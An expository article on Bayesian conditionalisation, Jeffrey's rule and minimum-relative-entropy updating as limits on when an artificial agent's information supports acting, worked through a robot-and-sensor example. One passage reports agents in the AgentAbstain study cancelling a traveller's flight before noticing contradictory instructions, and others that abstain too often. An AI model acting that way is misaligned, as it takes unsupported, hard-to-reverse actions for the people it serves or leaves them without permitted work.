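# Bayesian and entropy-based updating as a limit on what artificial agents may do

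## What does it mean for an action to be supported by an agent's information?

An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in observations and chooses actions. It rarely knows the full state of the world, so it has to work with probabilities and revise them as observations come in. Bayesian updating is the standard way of revising them. Entropy-based updating is a related family of methods, which choose the probabilities closest to the old ones that still fit the new information. Researchers in decision theory, machine learning and AI safety have used both to make precise the intuitive requirement that an agent should take only the actions its information supports.

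Saying that information "supports" an action can mean that it gives the agent some reason to act, or that it gives enough reason. A robot whose sensor shows that a machine is clear of jams has some reason to start it. Whether it has enough depends partly on probabilities, such as how reliable the sensor is and how often machines jam. It also depends on how bad it would be to start a jammed machine and how much risk the people in charge will accept, which an update rule can't determine because they aren't questions about probability.

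### A robot, a machine and a sensor

Suppose a robot may start a machine, and there is a 10% chance that something is blocking it. The robot has a sensor that reads "clear" 95% of the time when the machine is clear and 20% of the time when it is blocked.

The robot is the agent. Its credence in a claim is its degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Its credence that the machine is blocked starts at 0.10. Evidence is what the agent learns. Here the evidence is that the sensor reads "clear", since the robot never observes that the machine is clear. The prior is the agent's credence before it takes a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is its credence afterwards.

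Conditionalisation is the usual rule for updating credences on new evidence. It sets the new credence in a claim equal to the old credence in that claim given the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the procedure into two steps. The agent first drops to zero its credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes, then scales up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1.

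It helps to picture 1,000 mornings. On 100 of them the machine is blocked, and on 20 of those the sensor reads "clear" anyway. On the other 900 the machine is clear, and the sensor reads "clear" on 855. A "clear" reading excludes all the mornings on which the sensor read "blocked", which leaves 875. The machine is blocked on 20 of these, or 2.3%. Bayes' theorem is the same calculation in symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

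P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(blocked | "clear") = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.875 ≈ 0.023

Now let the robot take a second reading, and suppose that the sensor's errors on the two occasions are independent of each other. The posterior from the first reading becomes the prior for the second. Equivalently, the robot can go back to the start and multiply in both readings at once:

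(0.20² × 0.10) / (0.20² × 0.10 + 0.95² × 0.90) = 0.004 / 0.81625 ≈ 0.0049

Two "clear" readings bring the chance of a blockage down to 0.49% if their errors are independent. But if a smear on the lens caused the first error, it will probably cause the second one too. If the second reading is bound to repeat the first, the robot learns nothing from it and should keep its estimate at 2.3%.

The same arithmetic works for any number of hypotheses and observations. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to whole theories of the world. A theory's posterior is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability of each observation under that theory. If the observations are independent, their order doesn't affect the result.

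| Sensor readings so far | Credence that the machine is blocked | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.47 |
| One "clear" | 2.3% | 0.16 |
| Two "clear" | 0.49% | 0.04 |
| One "blocked" | 64% | 0.94 |
| One "clear", one "blocked" | 27% | 0.84 |

All of these numbers depend on the prior, and conditionalisation does not supply one. Subjective Bayesians, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require more, typically that credences be spread evenly unless there is a reason to do otherwise. A robot that started at 50% because it knew nothing about how often machines jam would still be at 17% after the "clear" reading that took the first robot to 2.3%. An agent's "information" therefore has to include the basis for its prior as well as its sensor readings.

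The last column of the table comes from information theory. Shore (2013), in *Relative Entropy, Probabilistic Inference, and AI*, begins with the information gained by learning that a proposition is true, which is minus the logarithm of its probability, so that unlikely news carries more information. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all the possibilities:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the robot's prior has 0.47. Relative entropy (also called KL divergence) measures how far one distribution q departs from another distribution p:

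H(q, p) = Σ qᵢ log (qᵢ / pᵢ)

Relative entropy is zero only when the old and new probabilities are identical. The robot's change from 10% to 2.3% is a small revision, with a relative entropy of 0.07 bits. A "blocked" reading raises the probability from 10% to 64%, which gives a relative entropy of 1.24 bits.

Entropy measures how certain an agent is, but not which state it believes to be true, so low entropy alone doesn't show that the agent knows enough to act. In the example, a robot that is 98% sure the machine is clear has the same entropy as one that is 98% sure it is blocked, yet whether the robot should use the switch depends on which of these it believes. Entropy can also rise when an agent learns something useful. A "blocked" reading doubles the robot's entropy, even though the robot has learned something important. Averaged over both possible readings, the fall in entropy and the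 relative entropy are both 0.21 bits.

### Three versions of the requirement

We need two more terms to state the requirement properly. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, so a large omelet might get 10 and a ruined one 0. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each state of the agent's information, such as "start the machine after a 'clear' reading, and otherwise leave it off".

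The weakest version of the requirement is that an action can depend only on what the agent has observed. Call it the information limit. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey of planning under uncertainty, build it into their definition of a policy, which takes as its input the observable history: the agent's past observations and actions, and nothing else. "Start the machine if it is clear" is not a policy the robot can follow. "Start the machine if the sensor reads 'clear'" is. On the discussion site LessWrong, royf (2012), in *The Bayesian Agent*, put the point in terms of probability. Given the observable history, the action and the state of the world are independent:

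P(action, state | history) = P(action | history) × P(state | history)

If an agent's action were still correlated with the state of the world given the agent's information, the agent would be clairvoyant. The agent does not have to store the whole history because, as royf explains, the posterior over the current state of the world keeps everything in the history that bears on that state.

Few policies fail this test. With one sensor reading and two options, the robot has four deterministic policies: always start, never start, start on "clear", and start on "blocked". All four satisfy the information limit, even the perverse policy of starting on "blocked". The limit is closer to a fact about what agents can do than to a norm about what they should do.

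An agent's information matters when judging its actions. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested software agents that act on stored memories, some of which were out of date. A case with a stale memory can look identical to one with a sound memory until the agent makes its first check, so no policy could treat the two differently at that step. An agent that does worse there than an all-knowing rival has made no mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore compared their agent's decisions with those of a planner that had only the same information.

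A much stronger version says that the agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility under its posterior. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences:

EU(action) = Σ P(state | evidence) × utility(action, state)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) separates expected utility theory into a probability function, a utility function, and a norm that combines them, and illustrates it with a cook deciding whether to crack one more egg into an omelet. A fresh egg makes a large omelet, a rotten egg ruins it, and leaving the egg out makes a small omelet. Suppose the large omelet is worth 10, the small one 6, and the ruined one 0. The cook should then crack the egg if the chance that it is fresh exceeds 60%. If the small omelet is worth 9 instead, the chance must exceed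 90%. A cook who is 80% sure the egg is fresh should therefore crack it in the first case but not in the second, although the evidence is the same.

Taken strictly, this expected-utility rule permits only the best action, or any of the best if several tie. This standard is demanding, and people who build planners often use a weaker one. Boutilier and colleagues describe work that accepts any plan whose probability of reaching the goal exceeds a set threshold.

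In the remaining version, the agent may act only if its posterior passes a test. Otherwise it must abstain, which means declining the proposed action and falling back on a default. Bengio and colleagues study guardrails of this kind, the simplest of which rejects an action if the posterior probability of harm is above a fixed limit. Such a rule may permit several of the available actions, or none, and in their experiments the run ends when the guardrail has rejected every action.

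The test used by the agent that Wang and colleagues designed has three parts. The agent acts only if the expected loss is within a cap, the expected loss is no greater than the loss from abstaining, and the probability of a loss above the cap is within a separate limit. The probability limit rules out some actions whose expected loss is acceptable. For example, a 2% chance of losing 100 has an expected loss of 2, which is within a cap of 5, but the agent would not act if it allowed at most a 1% chance of losing more than 5.

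Abstaining has drawbacks that a threshold rule can hide. In one of Wang and colleagues' test environments, their gate approved no harmful actions, while an agent that always went ahead did harm in two thirds of cases. But the gate let the agent proceed only 44% of the time. Not acting may also be risky, since a machine that stays off can spoil its contents.

An agent also has to abstain before it acts, and current systems do not always do this. In tests reported in *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some agents cancelled a traveller's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. *AgentAbstain* counts an action being "epistemically unjustified" as a reason to abstain, alongside its being incorrect or harmful. The study tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, a single change turned a task the agent should carry out into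 one it should decline, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models were below 50%.

### What the 2.3% leaves open

The robot has one "clear" reading and a 2.3% credence that the machine is blocked. May it start the machine?

The information limit permits the robot to start, but it would also have permitted starting after a "blocked" reading. Under the expected-utility rule, the decision depends on whether a jam would cause a minute's delay or the loss of an operator's hand. Under a threshold rule, a 5% threshold lets the robot start now, a 1% threshold makes it wait for a second "clear" reading, and a 0.1% threshold prevents it from starting even after three, which leave the risk at 0.104%. No run of "clear" readings reduces the risk to zero, because a blocked machine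 can always produce another one, so a robot that had to be certain would never start.

It is also not obvious whether the limit should apply to the risk of each action or to the combined risk of a series. If the robot starts 25 machines, each after a single "clear" reading and each with an independent 2.3% risk, the chance that at least one was blocked is about 44%. Someone who would accept the risk of a single start might reasonably refuse the whole series.

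Wang and colleagues describe an office agent that has a customer's shipping address, sixty days old, with a recorded confidence of 0.72. The agent can reasonably send routine printed documents there without checking. Before sending something valuable, it should confirm the address, and decline if it cannot. Wang and colleagues also prove that, if checks are easy and reliable enough, the best first step shifts from proceeding to checking as the harm from an error increases, even though the agent's belief about the address stays the same. If the check is imperfect and the harm is great enough, the agent should decline without checking, because even a favourable result would leave too much risk.

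Part of the difficulty is that "support" is ambiguous. *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* uses the statistician Richard Royall's 1997 distinction between three questions about a positive test: what to believe, how strong the evidence is, and what to do. Strong evidence for a claim can still leave the claim improbable. Suppose only 1% of machines at a site jam, and the same sensor reads "blocked". That reading is 16 times as likely from a blocked machine as from a clear one, so it is strong evidence of a blockage. But the robot's credence in a blockage rises only to 14%, so the machine is probably clear. The robot must still decide whether to start it or send for an engineer.

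## How should beliefs change with new information, and when do the rules mislead?

A "clear" reading is an easy kind of evidence to handle because the robot knows exactly what it has learned and can conditionalise on it. For any claim A and evidence E:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E)

The robot must be certain of E to apply the rule. Information often arrives in other forms. For example, the robot may get only a blurred view of the sensor's display, or an engineer may tell it an average. Philosophers and physicists have extended conditionalisation to cover both cases. But an agent can follow any of these rules perfectly and still reach a belief that its evidence doesn't support.

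### Uncertain evidence

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that makes nothing certain. In Jeffrey's example, which Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, retells, someone glimpses a tablecloth in a dim room and comes away 60% confident that it is green and 40% confident that it is blue. Jeffrey's rule starts from a set of mutually exclusive claims E₁, E₂, … that cover all the possibilities, and from the new credences x₁, x₂, … in them. It leaves the credences conditional on each of those claims as they were:

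P_new(A) = Σ xᵢ × P_old(A | Eᵢ)

Suppose a smear on the display leaves the robot only 70% sure that the reading was "clear". Its credence in a blockage would be 2.3% after a "clear" reading and 64% after a "blocked" one, so it now becomes

0.70 × 0.023 + 0.30 × 0.64 ≈ 0.21

This is twice the 10% it started with, although "clear" is still the likelier reading. The probability rose because the robot was 87.5% sure of a "clear" reading before it looked, and the glimpse lowered that to 70%.

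Jeffrey's rule doesn't determine the 70%. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap raised this problem with Jeffrey in 1957, and Schwarz thinks nobody has found a plausible answer since. The right number depends on the glimpse, but also on what the agent already believed and had already seen. If one look at the tablecloth raises someone's credence in green from 30% to 60%, a second look from the same spot should hardly change it. A look from another angle should change it more, even if the light is just as dim.

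Schwarz asks how to build a robot with imperfect sensors. He proposes giving the robot probabilities for each signal in each state of the world and letting it conditionalise on the signal it receives. The robot becomes certain only that this signal arrived. In the smear example, it would treat the blurred image as its evidence and work out how often a "clear" display looks like that. The 70% would then be a result of the calculation, whereas Jeffrey's rule accepts any number as an input, even one the agent has no grounds for.

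### Information as a constraint on belief

In *Entropic Inference* (2010), the physicist Ariel Caticha defines information more generally, as a constraint on rational beliefs that restricts which credences an agent may hold afterwards. A "clear" reading requires the robot's credence that the sensor read "clear" to be 1, while the smeared display requires it to be 0.7. A reported average also constrains the credences but doesn't fix any one of them.

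Usually many distributions satisfy the constraint. Minimum relative entropy updating selects the one closest to the prior, as measured by relative entropy. The idea is that an agent should revise its beliefs only as far as the new information requires. Caticha puts a minus sign in front of relative entropy, so he describes this as maximising entropy.

To justify measuring closeness by relative entropy, Caticha starts with a broad family of possible measures and eliminates those that give the wrong answer in cases where the right answer seems clear. Information about one part of the possibilities shouldn't change the relative credences within the rest. Relabelling the possibilities shouldn't change the result, and neither should treating independent systems together or separately. Relative entropy is the only measure that meets all these requirements. Someone who rejects one of them can reject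 the conclusion, and Caticha claims to show that the rival measures fail, not that the method always gives correct inferences.

Minimum relative entropy updating contains both of the other rules. Let p be the prior and q any distribution that gives the claims Eᵢ their required credences xᵢ. The relative entropy then splits into two sums:

H(q, p) = Σ xᵢ log (xᵢ / p(Eᵢ)) + Σ xᵢ H(q(· | Eᵢ), p(· | Eᵢ))

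The information fixes the first sum, so it is the same for every candidate q. The second sum is never negative and is zero exactly when q leaves the credences conditional on each Eᵢ unchanged. Jeffrey's rule therefore gives the closest distribution. If one of the xᵢ is 1 and the others are 0, Jeffrey's rule becomes conditionalisation.

The constraint doesn't have to be true, because on Caticha's definition false information is still information if the agent accepts it, though a rational agent must use some judgement before accepting it. In *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*, Caticha (2008) also accepts that priors always keep a subjective element, but holds that the rules for updating them are objective. So even on this view, a bad prior or a bad constraint can make the posterior wrong, however carefully the agent updates.

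### A die that averages 4.5

Edwin Jaynes, the physicist who introduced the maximum entropy method, illustrated it with a die. A fair die averages 3.5. Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 1/6 in each face and then learns only that the average is 4.5. With a uniform prior, the distribution closest to the prior is also the one with the highest entropy. It has the form

qₖ = e^(λk) / Σⱼ e^(λj)

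where k is the number on the face. The average fixes λ at about 0.371, which makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the one below it. The probabilities rise from 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six.

Other distributions also average 4.5, such as that of a die that lands only on three and six, equally often. But its relative entropy to the fair die is 1.58 bits, compared with 0.26 bits for the maximum entropy solution. An agent that adopted this distribution would be certain that a five never comes up, which the average gives no reason to believe.

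Whether 0.347 is the right credence in a six depends on where the 4.5 came from. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2003) describe a favourable case, in which the figure is the average of a large number of outcomes and minimum relative entropy updating gives almost the same answer as conditionalising on that average. Suppose someone rolls a fair die several times and reports only that the rolls averaged 4.5. Two rolls must then total 9, so neither can be a one or a two. Four rolls must total 18, which can happen in 80 equally likely ways. The credences that a particular roll showed each face are as follows.

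| Face | Before the report | Two rolls averaged 4.5 | Four rolls averaged 4.5 | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.240 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.347 |

The numbers approach the maximum entropy solution as the number of rolls increases, but they apply to rolls that have already happened. If the agent knows the die is fair, its credence in a six on the next roll is still 1/6, because independent rolls carry no information about one another. To predict the next roll from the old average, the agent needs credences about how the die might be loaded, and a uniform prior over the six faces doesn't include any.

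### Why conditionalise?

The laws of probability restrict an agent's credences at any one time but not how those credences change, so conditionalisation needs a separate argument.

One argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. The philosopher David Lewis devised a version spread over time, often called a Dutch strategy, which Paul Teller published in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates it with an agent about to learn whether a claim T is true. The agent's credence is 1/5 in T and 1/10 in S and T together, so its credence in S given T is 1/2.

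Suppose the agent plans to move to a credence of 0.3 in S if it learns T. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells it two tickets today:

- For 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if S and T are both true and refunds the price if T is false.
- For 4 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if T is true.

Both prices are fair given the agent's current credences. If T turns out false, the agent gets its 50 cents back and is down 4 cents. If T turns out true, the bookmaker offers 30 cents for the first ticket, which the agent now considers fair. The agent loses 20 cents on that ticket and gains 16 on the other, so it is again down 4 cents. If the agent had planned to conditionalise, the bookmaker would have had to offer 50 cents and made nothing. If the planned credence is above one half, the bookmaker can take the opposite side of each bet.

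The bookmaker's profit depends on knowing the agent's plan. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* points out that an agent isn't vulnerable to this strategy if it adopts a new credence after learning T without following a rule it specified in advance. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) therefore states the norm as a requirement on plans: an agent that will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive claims should plan to conditionalise on whichever it learns. The restriction to plans matters less for a programmed agent than for a person, since a programmed update rule is already a plan.

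This style of argument may also be unreliable. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* observes that a similar argument supports the Reflection Principle, roughly that an agent's present credence should match what it expects its future credence to be. That principle has convincing counterexamples. If a robot knows that a software fault will make it certain by noon that the machine is clear, it shouldn't be certain of that now. The philosopher Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate good betting arguments from bad ones, but the article argues that the test misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. A guaranteed loss therefore doesn't by itself show that a way of updating is irrational.

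Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, leave bets out of it and look for the rule that an agent should expect to bring it closest to the truth. The robot can run this comparison itself. Let its penalty be the squared difference between its credence in a blockage and the truth, which is 1 if the machine is blocked and 0 if it is clear. If it plans a credence of c after a "clear" reading and b after a "blocked" one, its expected penalty is

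0.02(1 − c)² + 0.855c² + 0.08(1 − b)² + 0.045b²

The four weights are the probabilities of the four combinations of machine and reading. The expected penalty is lowest, at 0.048, when c = 0.023 and b = 0.64, the same values that conditionalisation gives. It would be 0.065 for a robot that believed its sensor outright and 0.090 for one that ignored the sensor.

The result holds for every strictly proper measure of accuracy, meaning one by which an agent with probabilistic credences always expects its own credences to be more accurate than any others. The argument fails without this condition. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, a robot with a credence of 10% would expect to do better by moving to 0%, without any evidence.

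Greaves and Wallace, like Lewis, evaluate a plan before the evidence arrives. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) defends an argument by Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew that applies afterwards. Once the robot has a "clear" reading, it keeps only the first two terms of the sum, and their total is still smallest at a credence of 0.023. But this assumes that the robot should weight the remaining possibilities by its old credences, which someone who doubts conditionalisation may not accept.

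Schoenfield (2017) identifies another limitation in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*. Greaves and Wallace's result depends on the agent being certain that it will learn a claim exactly when the claim is true. Agents often lack this certainty. Someone about to turn on the radio may learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it could be raining there without the radio mentioning it. Schoenfield proves that in such cases the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to conditionalise on having learned the claim, not on the claim itself.

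Conditionalising on a fact can give a very different answer from conditionalising on how things looked. In *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, Schwarz discusses someone who always recognises a friend at the door but sometimes mistakes a stranger for the friend. Suppose friend and stranger are equally likely, and the person makes this mistake with half of the strangers. Conditionalising on "it is my friend" would produce certainty. Conditionalising on "it looked like my friend to me" gives 2/3, which is how often the friend is really there when it looks that way.

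### Evidence that someone has selected

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2. The contestant learns both that the car is not behind door 3 and that the host chose to open that door, a choice affected by the car's position. Conditionalising only on "the car is not behind door 3" ignores the host's choice and leaves doors 1 and 2 equally likely, which suggests that switching makes no difference.

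If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others and opens door 3 with some probability r. The contestant's credence that the car is behind door 1 should then be

P(car behind 1 | host opens 3) = r / (1 + r)

If the host chooses at random between two goats, r = 1/2 and the probability that the car is behind the contestant's original door is 1/3, so switching wins two times in three. That probability reaches its maximum of 1/2 only if the host always opens door 3 when he can, so switching is never the worse choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) therefore recommends that a contestant always switch if they don't know the host's habits and want the best guaranteed chance of winning. If the host had opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, the probability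 would have been 1/2, even though the contestant would have seen the same goat behind the same door.

Grünwald and Halpern describe the mistake as conditioning in the wrong space. The "naive" space contains only the possible positions of the car, while the "sophisticated" space also contains what the host would do in each case. Conditioning in the naive space gives the right answer only if the probability of receiving a report is the same in every state the report leaves open, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. In Monty Hall, if the player picks door 1, the host must open door 3 when the car is behind door 2, and door 2 when it is behind door 3. The condition would therefore require him to open both doors whenever the car is behind door 1, but he can open only one.

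The condition also fails in simpler cases. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) describes a die whose owner reveals only that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, tossing a coin to decide which to report if both are true. An agent that conditionalises on the first report will give each of the four numbers a credence of 1/4, but the right credences are 1/3 each for one and two, and 1/6 each for three and four. 1/4 cannot be correct for both reports, however the owner chooses between them. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the same problem arises with any two overlapping reports, unless the overlap is certain or impossible.

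A robot that relies on other people's data has the same problem. Suppose a technician takes ten readings with independent errors and sends the robot one that came out "clear", if there is one. A blocked machine produces at least one "clear" reading in 89% of such sets, and a clear machine almost always does, so the message should lower the robot's credence in a blockage only from 10% to 9%. A robot that treats the message as an ordinary reading will lower it to 2.3%. If it may start the machine whenever the risk is below 5%, it will start this one when its information doesn't support doing so, even though the reading is genuine and the arithmetic is correct.

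Conditioning in the naive space always works if the possible reports never overlap. It also works if the agent picks a sensor by a method unrelated to the state of the world and then takes whatever that sensor reads. But it is hard to tell whether a real case meets one of these conditions. Grünwald and Halpern use the example of a drug trial in which some patients drop out. If dropping out is unrelated to how a patient responds to the drug, the remaining patients are representative. But the trial's data can't show whether this is true, because the dropouts' responses are missing.

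The sophisticated space isn't always available either. Grünwald and Halpern's example is a soldier, Judy Benjamin, lost in a region with a Red half and a Blue half. Each half contains a headquarters area and a second company area, and Judy considers the four quarters equally likely. Before her radio dies, her headquarters tells her that if she is in the Red half, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area. To condition on this message, Judy would need to know what else headquarters might have said and when, which she would hardly have thought about before the call.

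Minimum relative entropy updating is attractive because it doesn't need any of that. But it raises Judy's credence that she is in Blue territory from 0.5 to about 0.53, which is odd because the message concerned only where she is if she is in Red. A more serious problem is that any reported odds other than even would also have raised her credence in Blue, so she could have predicted before the call that news of this kind would raise it. This can't happen to an agent that conditionalises, because its prior is the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by how likely it is to reach each of them.

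The entropy method has some support here. Suppose headquarters had said that if Judy was in Red, she was certainly in the headquarters area. That would have ruled out one quarter of the map, and both conditionalising and the entropy method would have raised the probability of Blue to 2/3. A milder message should plausibly raise it by a smaller amount. But whether even the extreme message should favour Blue depends on why headquarters sent it, just as what you can infer from the opened door in the Monty Hall problem depends on how the host chose it.

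Grünwald and Halpern show that Judy's message isn't an isolated case. Suppose an agent receives a report that gives new probabilities for two overlapping claims, such as a 30% chance that a machine is old and a 40% chance that it is damp, and might have received a different report about the same claims. Minimum relative entropy updating can match conditioning in the sophisticated space for both reports only if Jeffrey's rule could in effect have handled each of them, for example because updating on the figure for age already yields the figure for damp. Such coincidences have probability zero among all the pairs of numbers a report might contain. Grünwald and Halpern add that ignoring the extra information often works better, in a precise sense, than applying any of the three rules in the naive space.

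### When every hypothesis is false

An agent can take full account of how its evidence reached it and still go wrong if the truth isn't among the hypotheses it considers, a problem statisticians call misspecification. Jewson (2026) reviews this problem in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. Under certain regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy, so the agent becomes more and more certain of a false hypothesis.

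Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, that a machine jams on 10% of days or on 50% of days, and gives each a credence of one half. The machine actually jams on 25% of days. The relative entropy of the true distribution is 0.133 bits with respect to the 10% hypothesis and 0.189 bits with respect to the 50% hypothesis, so updating will favour the 10% hypothesis. After 25 jams in 100 days, the robot's credence in that hypothesis is 98%. After 250 jams in 1,000 days, the odds in its favour are about 5 × 10¹⁶ to 1. If the operators allow the robot to run any machine that jams on fewer than 15% of days, the robot will run this one, nearly certain that it meets the limit.

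More data made this worse. More data usually helps with a bad prior, because the prior's influence fades as observations accumulate, but Jewson notes that the effect of misspecification generally doesn't fade. The agent's stated uncertainty also becomes unreliable. In repeated samples, a range with 95% posterior probability may contain the best available value far less than 95% of the time.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that the posterior may not settle on the best available hypothesis. They generated each point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, the horizontal position was random and the height was random noise around zero. On tails, the point fell exactly at (0, 0). The learner had to fit a curve to the points, choosing from a flat line and increasingly complex alternatives. A flat line at height zero was the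 best hypothesis by every relevant measure, and the learner's prior gave the simplest model substantial weight.

As the data grew, the posterior moved to ever more complex models that predicted poorly. With 100 points and polynomials of up to degree 50, it fitted a curve with spurious wiggles. The same learner did well when Grünwald and van Ommen trained it without the points at (0, 0), which is surprising because those points lie exactly on the right line.

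The trouble arose because every hypothesis assumed that the noise is equally large everywhere. No single curve could describe data that were noisy in some places and exact in another. An average over many complex curves could imitate this pattern, because the curves agree near the origin and spread out elsewhere. Such an average assigned higher probability to the data than the best single hypothesis did, which is what Bayesian updating favors. But the learner needed to predict heights accurately, and its predictions got worse.

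Their repair is to make the agent learn more slowly. They raise the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × (probability of the data)^η

Setting η to 1 gives ordinary conditionalisation, and setting it to 0 prevents any learning. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses η by checking how well posteriors based on earlier data predict later data. In the polynomial example it chose about 0.4, which restored good predictions. It also performed nearly as well as ordinary conditionalisation when the hypotheses did include the truth. Letting the agent learn η by ordinary Bayesian updating didn't solve the problem.

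The experiments use artificial data, and Grünwald and van Ommen say that whether the same thing happens with real data needs further study. They also limit their recommendation to agents that need accurate predictions of a quantity. If all that matters is the probability assigned to the data, ordinary Bayesian updating is fine. So the best way to update can depend on what the agent will use its beliefs for, which complicates any approach that settles beliefs before considering actions.

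A lower learning rate would make the robot more cautious, but it can't supply a missing hypothesis. With η at 0.4, the robot's credence in the 10% jam rate would be 82% after 100 days instead of 98%, but after 1,000 days the odds would still be millions to one in favour of that false hypothesis. A wider set of hypotheses would help more. If the robot had given just 1% of its prior to the true jam rate of 25%, its credence in that rate would have risen above 99% after 100 days. But someone has to include that hypothesis at the start, and Jewson warns that even some very complex models can be misspecified.

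## How do updated beliefs determine which actions are rational?

After one "clear" reading, the robot has a credence of 2.3% that the machine is blocked. To turn that number into a decision, it has to compare what it could gain by starting with what it could lose. Let a successful start be worth 1, let leaving the machine off be worth 0, and let starting a blocked machine cost L. If p is the robot's credence in a blockage, then

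EU(start) = (1 − p) − pL

Starting is better than waiting when this is above zero, which means when

p < 1 / (1 + L)

If the loss from a jam is 20 times the gain from a successful start, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, and the robot should start. If the loss is 100 times the gain, the threshold falls to 1/101, or 1.0%, and the robot should wait. A second independent "clear" reading lowers p to 0.49%, which is low enough for the robot to start in both cases.

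The threshold now follows from the stakes, so nobody has to choose it. Some philosophers think an action can pass this test and still be wrong, either for moral reasons or because of the kind of evidence behind p, but expected utility theory has no further test.

Utilities must show how much better one outcome is than another, not just the order of the outcomes. In the omelet example, raising the value of the small omelet from 6 to 9 reversed the advice to a cook who was 80% sure the egg was good, although the order of the outcomes stayed the same. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the advice, so we can set two of the robot's utilities to 0 and 1 and describe its stakes with the single number L.

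### Why maximise expected utility?

One argument for the rule is that it works well in the long run. If L is 20 and the robot starts many machines, each after a single "clear" reading, its average gain per start will almost certainly be close to the expected 0.52. But this assumes that the starts are independent and that there are many of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people make some choices only once, and the result of one choice can change the odds or the value of the next. For example, a jam that wrecks the robot prevents any later starts.

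In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage gave an argument that doesn't depend on repetition. He derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among acts, where an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. A rational agent's preferences should meet certain conditions. One is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Savage illustrated another, the sure-thing principle, with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Democrat would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Republican would. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win.

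An agent's probabilities come from its preferences among bets. If an agent would rather bet on the machine being clear than on a coin landing heads, for the same prize, it considers a clear machine more likely than heads. With enough such comparisons, we can measure its credence as a number. If a robot is indifferent between betting on a blockage and betting, for the same prize, on drawing a red ball from an urn with 23 red balls out of 1,000, its credence in a blockage is 2.3%. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet all his conditions, there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

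This argument faces several objections. Savage requires the agent to have preferences about acts that could hardly exist, such as one that produces bliss for everyone in every state, including those in which a meteor has wiped out humanity. Some preferences that violate his conditions also look reasonable. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wired to a device with 1,000 settings, who gets $10,000 each time he turns up the electric shock by one imperceptible step. He may reasonably prefer each setting to the one before, yet prefer the first to the last. An agent might also behave as if it had certain credences without having them, because other combinations of beliefs and decision rules would fit the same preferences. This objection matters less for a robot whose credences are numbers in its program.

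Savage's conditions require an agent to have some probability function but don't connect that function to evidence. This omission matters for limiting action, because a robot that prefers to start the machine after every "blocked" reading can satisfy all the conditions if its prior is strange enough.

### What is another reading worth?

When L is 100, the robot should wait after one "clear" reading, which earns it nothing. Suppose it can take a second reading for free. If that reading is "blocked", the robot still waits. If it is "clear", the robot starts, and the chance that it does so wrongly is small. Before looking, the robot can work out what this policy is worth:

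0.95 × 0.977 − 100 × 0.20 × 0.0229 ≈ 0.928 − 0.457 ≈ 0.47

The second reading is therefore worth about 0.47, nearly half of a successful start. The robot should take it at any price below that.

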